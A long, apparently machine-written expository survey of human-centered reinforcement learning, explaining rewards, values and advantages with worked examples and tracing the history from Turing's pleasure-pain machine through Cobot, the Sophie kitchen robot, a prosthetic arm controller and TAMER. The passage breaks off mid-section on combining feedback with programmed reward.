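# Human-centered reinforcement learning, in which a trainer's feedback replaces the programmed reward

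## What it means to learn from a trainer's feedback

Human-centered reinforcement learning (HCRL) is a family of methods in which a person, called the trainer, teaches a computer agent, such as a robot or a game character, by watching it act and signaling approval or disapproval. The trainer writes no code, doesn't need to be able to do the task, and can give feedback with just two keys, one for good and one for bad. The agent adjusts its behavior from those signals alone. Researchers have used HCRL to teach agents to play Tetris, control a prosthetic arm, and take part in an online chat room. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares the approach to animal training, pointing out that people have used similarly simple signals to train animals to guide the blind and locate mines at sea.

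When a trainer presses the approval key, the agent receives only a number, which could mean several things. Sow and Taylor (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback*, observe that designers have to choose a meaning, and that they have usually equated the signal with some quantity from ordinary reinforcement learning. This section therefore explains those quantities first.

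### Rewards, values and advantages

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in some state (a description of its situation) takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. The reward comes from a rule written by a programmer, not from a trainer, and the rule stays fixed while the agent learns. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. Researchers model this setting as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

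The agent's aim is to make a weighted sum of rewards as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The weight γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, a distant reward counts as much as the next one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further away counts about a third as much, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts, which researchers call myopic learning. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that designers who use programmed rewards rarely set γ below 0.9.

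Three further quantities depend on the policy. V(s), the state value, is the discounted sum the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there. Q(s, a), the action value, is the sum it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in that state.

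Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor to a door. The programmer sets a reward of −1 for every step that does not reach the door and 0 for the step that does, with γ = 1. If the agent always walks straight ahead and is three steps away, it will receive −1, −1 and 0, so V is −2. If it first steps back, it receives −1 and then needs four more steps, whose rewards total −3, so Q for stepping back is −4 and the advantage is −2. Stepping forward has an advantage of zero because the agent was going to do that anyway.

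A second agent walks straight everywhere except at this spot, where it steps forward or back with equal probability. Q for stepping forward is still −2. Q for stepping back is −6, because the agent receives a total reward of −2 for stepping back and returning to the spot, then chooses at random again. V is the average of the two, −4, so the forward step now has an advantage of +2. The reward for the step is the same as before, but its advantage has changed because the agent's policy is worse. Under an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage.

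### A trainer in place of the reward function

MacGlashan and colleagues define an HCRL problem as one in which the agent acts in an environment described by a Markov decision process, but a human trainer supplies the numeric feedback instead of a fixed reward function. The trainer has a target policy in mind and conveys it by giving feedback as the agent acts. The agent's goal is to learn that policy rather than to maximize the feedback it receives. Maximizing feedback might be a means to that goal, and much of the field's history concerns whether it is a good one. The feedback is evaluative, meaning that it indicates how good the agent's behavior was but not what the agent should do instead.

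The definition is somewhat idealized because it assumes that the trainer has a view about every state. In their experiments, Knox and Stone instructed paid online workers to teach a simulated robot "to find the water as fast as possible" and let them choose how. A trainer can want the robot to reach the water without having decided on each turn it should take. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who gives useful feedback on a skill that the athlete performs better than the coach. They also report a case in which agents became better at the task than their trainers. Under a strict reading of the definition, such an agent has failed to learn its target policy, though most trainers would presumably be pleased with it.

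The setting has several names. Broekens (2011), in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, gives "interactive reinforcement learning" and "shaping" as synonyms. "Shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and in work on animals it means reinforcing closer and closer approximations of the desired behavior. Knox and Stone use the word in that sense in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, but warn that computer scientists more often use it to mean adding an extra signal to the environment's own reward. The meaning of "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" varies more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) it refers to exactly the setting described here, while Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also include advice about actions, preferences and demonstrations. "HCLR", which appears alongside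 HCRL in the manuscript by Sow and Taylor, is a misprint.

Two related methods also rely on people. In learning from demonstration, the agent imitates a person performing the task, so the person has to be able to do it. In learning from comparisons, the person sees two stretches of behavior and picks the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that this format has become so common that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" often refers only to it.

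### Two objectives

Knox and Stone split the designer's job into two steps. The designer first defines a learning objective, a quantity computed from the trainer's feedback, such as the expected sum of all future feedback. The designer then supplies an algorithm that improves on that quantity with experience. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and people will ultimately judge the result by it, but the agent has no access to it.

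An agent can therefore do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task, even when the algorithm works perfectly. The designer chooses the formula that turns feedback into an objective, and the trainer usually does not know it. In Knox and Stone's experiments, trainers had one key for reward and one for punishment, and they knew that pressing faster made a stronger signal. They did not know that the keys stood for +1 and −1, and nobody would expect them to work out what a discounted sum of those numbers would favor. They were only judging whether the robot's last few moves were good. If some odd behavior collects more total approval than the behavior the trainer wants, a stronger optimizer will find it sooner. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that when feedback counts as reward, trainers have to make sure the agent cannot exploit it, which limits how they can teach.

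Suppose a trainer replaces the programmed reward in the corridor. The agent starts five steps from the door, and the exercise ends when it reaches the door. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the door and nothing for a step back. Knox and Stone describe much the same strategy, in which a trainer teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every move that fits that goal and withholding reward for the rest. The task objective is to reach the door. The learning objective might be to maximize the sum of all future feedback, or only the feedback for the next step. An agent maximizing the sum can collect more by repeatedly stepping back and forward than by going straight to the door, although the trainer's strategy looks sensible under either objective.

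### What a designer has to assume about the trainer

Choosing a learning objective means guessing how people give feedback, and most basically what their signal measures. A trainer's +1 for a step forward could be a reward, which is valuable in itself and which the agent should accumulate. It could be a forecast that the step leads to good results in the long run, which makes it resemble a Q-value. It could be a label meaning "this is the right action here", in which case a second +1 for the same step only adds confidence. Or it could be an advantage, meaning "better than you usually do". *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) treats reward, policy and advantage feedback as all likely to be used by trainers, so an agent should respond well to each.

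Researchers had early doubts about treating a trainer's feedback as reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) set out to test whether the reward people give is compatible with the reward that standard algorithms expect. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (the 2026 framework paper) presents the recognition that the two are incompatible as the central theoretical contribution of this research.

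The names for these readings can mislead, however, so it is safer to look at how an algorithm uses the feedback than at what its designers call it. TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Zhang and colleagues class it among the methods that treat feedback as a value, while Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, say that it treats feedback as a one-step reward. Both descriptions are defensible, because an action's reward and its value are the same number when the discount factor γ is 0.

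A designer also has to decide how consistent to assume the trainer is. Ji and Chen examined live feedback from 50 people, who each scored an agent on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 for five or ten minutes in each of three video games. The agents also received a sparse programmed reward, so the study is not HCRL in the strict sense. Ji and Chen plotted short clips of play so that similar clips lay close together, and neighboring clips often had very different scores. The pattern was clear in two games and weaker in the third, a bowling game in which little changes on the screen. Their explanation is that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect results. That seems plausible, but the plots cannot establish it, because scores would also vary if trainers' attention lapsed or if similar-looking clips differed in some way that mattered to the trainer.

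Trainers also differ in their strategies. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Loftin and others in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, some concentrated on punishment, and some did very little. A trainer's strategy depended partly on their experience with training pets.

A trainer whose feedback changes over time may still be following a consistent rule, one that takes the agent's recent performance into account. For example, the trainer might praise a wandering agent's first step toward the door but say nothing about its hundredth. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent. Policy-independent feedback would be the same for a given action in a given state, however well the agent had been behaving. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which policy-dependence and fatigue explain equally well.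 MacGlashan and colleagues ran an experiment to distinguish the two explanations, and the results favored policy-dependence. A trainer who tries to judge the agent against its current policy still cannot see that policy and has to estimate it from the agent's actions.

Feedback also arrives late, because people typically respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. In Knox and Stone's grid world, a board on which the robot moves one cell at a time, each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, so a signal would usually arrive during the step it was about or the next one. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so by the time its trainer pressed a key, it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions. Working out which earlier actions a signal was about is called credit assignment, and an error here can reverse the lesson. If the agent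 in the corridor steps forward and then back, a late +1 meant for the step forward may be credited to the step back.

One remedy for the delay in a trainer's feedback is to assume it is fixed and apply each signal to what the agent was doing that many steps earlier. Another is to spread the signal over several recent actions, according to how probable each length of delay is. Knox and Stone spread the signal this way in their grid world and treated every delay between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds as equally likely, a narrower range than 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

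Silence also needs an interpretation, and a designer may easily assume one without noticing. The trainer in the corridor says nothing after a step back, so silence there means "wrong". An algorithm that records silence as a reward of zero will rank the step back below the step forward, as the trainer intends, but one that skips moments without feedback will learn nothing about the step back. If the signal is an advantage, zero means "no better or worse than usual", and the agent should leave its policy as it is. MacGlashan and colleagues count this in favor of the advantage reading, because an agent that already behaves well does not unlearn its behavior when the trainer stops commenting.

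None of these conventions suits every trainer. Silence suggests an error if the trainer mostly rewards, but approval if the trainer mostly punishes. Instructions can also change what silence means. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Cederborg and others told trainers that the agent would take their silence as positive, or as negative. The agent performed well only when it interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told it would. Other researchers have built methods that allow for a trainer who has stopped paying attention.

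## 1948 to 2008: the trainer's signal treated as ordinary reward

Alan Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, described a machine that a teacher could train with two signals, "pleasure" and "pain". The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal situations and looks up what to do in a table. At the start, most of the table is blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills it in at random, marks the choice as tentative and carries on. A pain signal erases every tentative entry, so the machine has to guess again, and a pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent.

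Turing's signals are closer to commands to save or discard changes than to rewards in the modern sense, because the machine doesn't add them up or choose actions to get more of them. The machine still has a severe credit assignment problem. A teacher who sends a pleasure signal after one good action also makes permanent every bad guess since the last signal.

Turing simulated the machine on paper and trained it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. He found the method a little disappointing. He first had to apply pain continuously for thousands of steps and record what the machine did, until he could work out which hidden situation it was in at any moment. He acknowledged that nobody teaches a child this way. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he raised the more general worry that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment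 cannot receive more information than the number of signals the teacher sends. He concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders.

By the early 1990s, researchers had algorithms that learned from programmed rewards, and some began to add a teacher. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) combined such an algorithm with a teacher who could tell the learner which actions to take. Such advice carries more information than approval does. The first large public trial of learning from approval came in 2000.

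### Cobot and its 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world, founded in 1990 and laid out as a mansion whose rooms serve as chat channels. Its users talk to one another and act on one another with typed verbs such as "comfort" and "hug". The program Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, where there were usually five to twenty people. At first it only responded to others, by holding crude conversations and reporting statistics such as which users interacted most. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users directed about 3 of every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot before it offered these statistics, and more than 50 afterwards.

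In May 2000 Cobot's designers let it act unprompted and learn from how people responded. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes the first five months. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four raised sports or politics, by proposing the topic or quoting a sentence from the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces, for example, that they are tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users who had not yet interacted, or stay silent.

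Any user could train Cobot with the verbs "reward" and "punish". Its designers also counted as feedback the verbs that people already used on it for fun, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them smaller values. The program credited all feedback to Cobot's latest unprompted action, and the learning algorithm passed part of the credit back to earlier ones. Users' reaction time hardly mattered because the actions were minutes apart. However, users sometimes rewarded a reply that Cobot had made in conversation, and the program wrongly credited the unprompted action instead.

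Cobot kept a separate learner for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for this. First, people have different tastes, and a single learner would have had to discover that it matters who is present. Second, a single learner would have needed to represent which of about 250 people were present, which was hopeless with fewer than 700 training examples a month. Third, the designers expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the feedback and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

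As expected, a few enthusiasts gave much of the feedback. Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions in the five months, and people gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave any, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more. One person, called User M in the papers, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the total.

For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to choosing among the nine actions at random. It learned much more about a few users. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them with probability 0.99. User S, who gave feedback on 69 actions, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for S chose these with probability 0.38, against 0.11 under random choice. Cobot's behavior shifted noticeably toward each user's preferences when that user was in the room, and it chose more evenly among the actions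 when that user left.

Some of the learned preferences depended on circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home room, which was usually empty, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than P showed when others were around.

Isbell and colleagues judged success by comparing the policy for each user with the rewards that user had given, and for M and S the two matched closely. In the terms of the previous section, this measures Cobot on its learning objective. It is harder to know whether Cobot did what M wanted. A person who likes roll calls best may still not want them 99 times out of 100, but a program that maximizes reward will choose its second-best action only to explore.

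### Why the reward went down

Cobot's average reward fell, although a rising average is the usual sign of success in reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues suggest two causes. Tastes in LambdaMOO changed over time, and novelties that had delighted people often came to annoy them. People who were satisfied with Cobot also stopped commenting, since they saw no need to keep praising correct behavior or to punish an occasional mistake.

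The data give some support to the second explanation. If users had only become more annoyed, punishments would have replaced rewards, and the total amount of feedback, ignoring its sign, could have stayed level. That total also fell, both across all users and for M and S individually, while Cobot was learning what M and S liked. But boredom with training would produce the same decline, an ambiguity that MacGlashan and colleagues later tested.

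Either way, the decline is a problem for treating approval as reward. A programmed reward function continues to reward good behavior indefinitely, so a fall in reward means that the behavior has got worse. With Cobot, a fall could mean that the behavior had improved. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate and perhaps inappropriate measure of performance in this setting. They still had Cobot maximize reward, and the same objection seems to apply to that choice.

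### A kitchen robot and its teachers

Cobot's designers could observe their trainers only through the log of an online world, but Thomaz and colleagues brought 18 people into an experiment to see how they would teach. The participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, each with two to seven available actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a programmed reward of −1, so the trainers were not quite the only source of reward.

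Trainers could send a message at any time by dragging the mouse up for positive or down for negative, which produced a number between −1 and 1. To make the message about a particular object, they clicked on that object first. The instructions described these messages as feedback and stated that trainers could not tell Sophie what to do. Trainers continued for as long as they thought necessary, and were then paid $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone.

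Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each action it makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the new state s′, discounted by γ. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward this sum. Thomaz and colleagues set α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75, and used the trainer's number as r.

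Suppose all estimates start at zero, and Sophie picks up the flour, puts it in the bowl and receives +1. The estimate for putting flour in the bowl rises to 0.3. The estimate for picking up the flour stays at zero until Sophie does it again on a later attempt, when it rises only to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Sophie therefore shows little immediate reaction to praise, and the benefit tends to appear after it restarts. Many trainers noticed the delay and described Sophie as learning in stages. All but one of them succeeded in teaching the task.

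Many of the trainers used the signal to suggest what Sophie should do next. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of the messages about particular objects concerned the object Sophie had just used. The clearest evidence is that 15 trainers sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Sophie could not have done anything useful with either yet, so these messages could only mean something like "pick this up". Q-learning cannot represent such a request, and it credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done.

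The interface probably encouraged this by giving trainers a way to point at things. A trainer with only two keys would have had fewer opportunities. But the wish to guide didn't come from the interface. In interviews, several trainers said they had tried to direct Sophie with object messages and that it "didn't seem to work". Many gave up on these messages as the session went on.

Trainers also gave mostly positive signals, 69.8% on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the robot's improvement does not fully explain the pattern. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, and some said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on negative signals because the robot did not visibly react to them. Later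 work gives the first explanation some support, because trainers who had a separate button for encouragement used the feedback channel less for that purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not account for this surplus of positive signals, which Knox and Stone later found can lead an agent to avoid its goal.

The third finding seems to contradict the Cobot result. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline as people got used to the task, but it rose. Trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one or more per action. The proposed explanation is that people gave more feedback because they realized it was working.

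The two results can be reconciled, since feedback may well rise while a trainer is making progress and fall once there is little left to correct. Trainers in the kitchen experiment could end the session and collect their payment once they were satisfied, so the experiment had no long period in which a contented trainer watched a competent robot. Cobot's trainers, who were unpaid, had such a period, and it lasted for months.

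### A second channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving trainers another way to communicate. In the new version of the game, the left mouse button still sent feedback, while the right button let a trainer point at an object just before Sophie acted. The algorithm then tried to choose an available action that involved the object. This guidance affected which action Sophie tried but didn't change the rule for learning from reward. The right button was close to the kind of "unemotional" channel that Turing had recommended.

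In Thomaz and colleagues' study of feedback and guidance, trainers who could guide Sophie needed on average 49% fewer attempts and 55% fewer actions to teach the cake task than those who could only give feedback. Sophie also visited about half as many different states, which suggests that much of the gain came from spending less time on useless parts of the kitchen. Some of it may have come from clearer feedback, since trainers no longer had to use praise to direct Sophie to objects, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

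In a further change, the robot Sophie responded to a negative signal by undoing its last action where it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up, so that trainers could see that the signal had registered. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) drew this line of work together and treated the trainer as someone who adapts to the learner and whose messages have several purposes. Q-learning still used the feedback as an ordinary reward.

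### A prosthetic arm trained in ten minutes

The same approach produced one of its best results in 2011. Some artificial arms respond to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and adjusting one to a new wearer usually requires a specialist and repeated calibration. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues asked whether a trainer's approval could be used instead. They recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied person who was reaching, relaxing and retracting an arm at ten-second intervals. A simulated arm then had to learn how fast to turn its elbow and wrist in response to the recording. The trainer watched the arm on a screen with the target posture drawn over it and pressed a key to give +0.5 or −0.5, while not pressing a key counted as zero.

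The controller had two parts. An actor chose the speed of each joint at random from a bell curve, whose center and width it could adjust. A critic estimated V from the trainer's feedback. Every 5 milliseconds the critic calculated an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so the actor moves the center of its curve toward the speeds it just tried; if δ is negative, the actor moves the center away from them. When good speeds become predictable, the curve narrows and the arm stops jittering.

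Training lasted 300,000 steps, or 25 minutes of recorded movement, and took less than ten minutes of the trainer's time. The trainer worked on the wrist and elbow separately before combining them. After training, the arm kept to its target postures most of the time, both on the training recording and on one made on a different day. The remaining errors included steady offsets, which Pilarski and colleagues attribute mostly to what the trainer chose to accept. This is a good result given that the trainer specified no joint angles or motor commands, but it comes from one person's muscles and a simulation, and the trainer could see the target posture on the screen throughout.

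Human delay probably did little harm even at this speed, because the target rarely changed. The controller itself did little to correct for the delay. It used eligibility traces, fading records of recent activity that let one signal affect several past actions, but with the settings in the paper a trace falls below 1% of its strength after four steps, or 20 milliseconds. Each key press also lingered in the reward signal, but by the paper's formula it drops to a hundredth of its value after one step. A key press was therefore credited mainly to what the arm was doing when the press arrived, rather than to what the trainer had seen a moment earlier. An arm in the right posture would usually still be there when the trainer pressed the key, which is not true of a robot in the middle of a turn.

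The controller's discount factor was 0.99, compared with 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie. Knox and Stone point out that the controller still gave little weight to future feedback because its steps were so short. It took 200 steps per second, and 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so it weighted feedback one second ahead at roughly an eighth of immediate feedback.

Silence from the trainer was a greater difficulty. If regular approval has brought the critic's estimate V to 2 both before and after a step, and the trainer then says nothing, δ is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 2, or −0.02, so the step counts as slightly worse than expected. This happens 200 times a second until the critic has learned to expect less. Pilarski and colleagues expected the actor to widen its curve and explore again when feedback stops or changes sharply. They thought this would be useful if the wearer now wants something different, but warned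 that prolonged inconsistency from the trainer could spoil a good policy. The controller has no way to distinguish these cases. Freezing learning after training would protect the policy, but the arm could then no longer adapt to its wearer. They preferred to keep the reward signal steady when the trainer is less involved, and left finding a way to do this to future work.

### How much these successes prove

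Cobot, Sophie and the arm controller all treated approval as reward, and all learned something useful from people who could not have programmed them. It is less clear that they succeeded because they treated approval as reward, since each had a short horizon. Cobot discounted feedback five actions ahead to about 17% of its value and Sophie to about 24%, while the arm controller had a horizon of barely a second. None of these experiments tested an agent that pursued a person's approval over the long run, which is the main commitment a designer makes by treating approval as reward.

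They also did not try the same feedback with an algorithm that interpreted it differently. With such steep discounting, an action's value consists largely of the approval the action itself receives, so an agent that only predicted approval, as TAMER does, might have done about as well.

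## 2008 to 2012: predicting the trainer's signal and acting on the prediction

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) designed an agent that predicts the trainer's approval of its next action and acts only on that prediction. The agent disregards whatever might follow that action, so its discount factor γ is 0.

With a programmed reward, γ = 0 would usually fail. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the reward is typically zero for every move except the last. A learner that considers only immediate reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. A person watching the game can immediately call a move bad because they can foresee what it will lead to. TAMER depends on this foresight. Knox and Stone assume that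 the trainer has already weighed each action's long-term effects, so the signal is a complete judgment of the action and the agent doesn't need to add up later feedback.

That assumption can fail in two ways. The trainer may not know the task well enough to foresee the consequences of an action, and the agent then inherits the trainer's mistakes. The trainer may also use the signal for something other than judging the agent's recent actions. Most of Sophie's trainers, for example, praised objects they wanted the agent to pick up. TAMER, like Q-learning, would credit such praise to a recent action.

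### How the agent learns and chooses

The agent's model of its trainer is a function Ĥ(s, a), the feedback it expects for action a in state s. In the early experiments this was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the state and what the action does to it:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

When the trainer sends a signal h, the agent compares it with the prediction and corrects each weight, by an amount that depends on the step size α:

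wᵢ ← wᵢ + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]fᵢ

Predicting the trainer's signal is supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to labeled examples. Here the examples are the agent's own actions, labeled with the trainer's signals.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has one feature that equals 1 when it steps forward and another that equals 1 when it steps back, and α is 0.2. The first +1 for a forward step raises the prediction from 0 to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36 and the third to 0.49. More praise brings the prediction closer to 1 but never beyond it. The prediction for a step back stays at 0, so the agent walks to the door instead of stepping back and forth for praise.

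The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without random exploration. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that this produced enough variety, because a trainer who dislikes an action can punish it until its prediction drops below that of another. Exploration therefore depends on the trainer, and this approach fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

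When the trainer is silent, a TAMER agent makes no correction, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. Its policy therefore stays the same when approval stops, unlike the policy of the prosthetic arm's controller. So a trainer who praises a step back by mistake can't correct the error by ignoring later steps back, and has to punish one.

Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, and cited Cobot as evidence. They therefore chose fitting methods that keep adjusting to new signals. But the model has no input for the agent's recent performance, so it can adjust to a change in standards only by overwriting what it learned under the old ones. MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a TAMER robot lose behavior it had learned.

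### Which action the signal was about

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so Knox and Stone could credit each signal to a single placement. In faster tasks, TAMER spreads each signal over recent actions, using a probability distribution for the delay that Knox and Stone based on studies of how long people take to respond to what they see. An action's credit is the probability that the delay falls within the interval when the action took place:

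c = ∫ f(x) dx

Here f is the probability density of the delay, and the integral runs from how long ago the action ended to how long ago it began. The shares of one signal add up to 1. The calculation assumes that the trainer was judging a single action, an assumption that Knox and Stone acknowledge will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds, and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the range that *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used for a robot. If the trainer presses the approval key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because the minimum delay in the model is 0.2 seconds. Each of the three actions before it fills 0.2 seconds of the 0.6-second range, so each gets a third of the +1. Earlier actions get nothing. If the trainer presses the key halfway through an action, the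 range covers all or part of the four actions before it, and their shares are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, changed the bookkeeping so that each action ends up with one label, the sum of its shares from every key press. With one press at time 0 and another 0.2 seconds later, the labels come out as follows:

| Action | When it took place (seconds) | Share of first +1 | Share of second +1 | Label |
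|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 to −0.6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | −0.6 to −0.4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | −0.4 to −0.2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D | −0.2 to 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| E | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the key twice strengthens the signal and narrows down which action it refers to. A bad action between two good ones still receives some of their praise, and only further feedback can distinguish it from them.

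The calculation allows for the trainer's delay but not for the agent's. The robot, Nexi, needed time to accelerate whenever it changed its action, so the trainer briefly still saw the old action while the program recorded the new one. Cameras also sometimes lost track of an object that Nexi was supposed to respond to, without the trainer noticing. Knox and colleagues report that such mismatches between what was happening and what the trainer believed was happening caused nearly all of their failed sessions. They made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see and judge it, and added an alarm for lost tracking.

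### Fast learning and a low ceiling

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each falling piece would land, and its model scored the resulting change in features such as column heights and the number of holes. A single judgment about making a hole could carry over to boards the trainer had never seen. Each trainer practiced on two agents, and the results come from the third. Those agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better.

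Knox and Stone compared these agents with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Learner | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

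TAMER's early lead is large, although the systems were not tested side by side. Another version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but it lost the skill by the fifth, and its designers rejected it.

The gap in final performance is far larger and favors the best program, which eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents. The trainers' judgment may not be the main reason, as Knox and Stone suspected the fixed step size and a model too simple to represent feedback well. A later experiment gives some support to the second explanation. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues gave the agent 46 features instead of 22, and 16 trainers using the ordinary display produced agents that cleared 927 lines on average. Those trainers could continue for up to a week, so the features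 may not account for all of the improvement.

Several of the autonomous programs got much worse after their peak, but Knox and Stone report that TAMER did not. Their evidence comes from training by one of the researchers. The nine participants mostly stopped training once the agent played well enough, and its policy could not change after that, so their sessions could not test the claim.

Knox and Stone's other test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them. The program chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to respond, so they spread each key press over three or four actions. Nineteen people each trained three agents, the first for practice, with 20 attempts per agent. An attempt of 200 actions takes half a minute at this pace,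 so training one agent took minutes.

This time Knox and Stone compared TAMER directly with two versions of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, which received a programmed reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the 3-attempt version throughout, and faster than the 20-attempt version until it caught up after five attempts. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. Programming knowledge did not seem to matter, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

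A similar pattern appeared in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that TAMER agents trained by one of the researchers reached 120 points in 12 attempts, while a Sarsa agent in earlier work had needed about 500. A more elaborate Sarsa program took about 50 attempts to reach 120 points, but by 300 attempts it scored 149, close to the best possible.

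### Combining feedback with a programmed reward

Trained agents learned quickly and then leveled off, while autonomous ones started slowly but often ended up performing better, so Knox and Stone tried to combine the two approaches. The combination is not HCRL in the strict sense, because the programmed reward defines success and the trainer's feedback only guides the agent. In the 2010 study, they tested eight ways of using a model of a trainer to help a Sarsa agent learn over 500 attempts. They tried each with two models from the mountain-car experiment, one of a typical trainer and one of the best of the 19.

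The most effective method, which they later named action biasing, adds the predicted feedback to the Q-value only when the agent chooses an action:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

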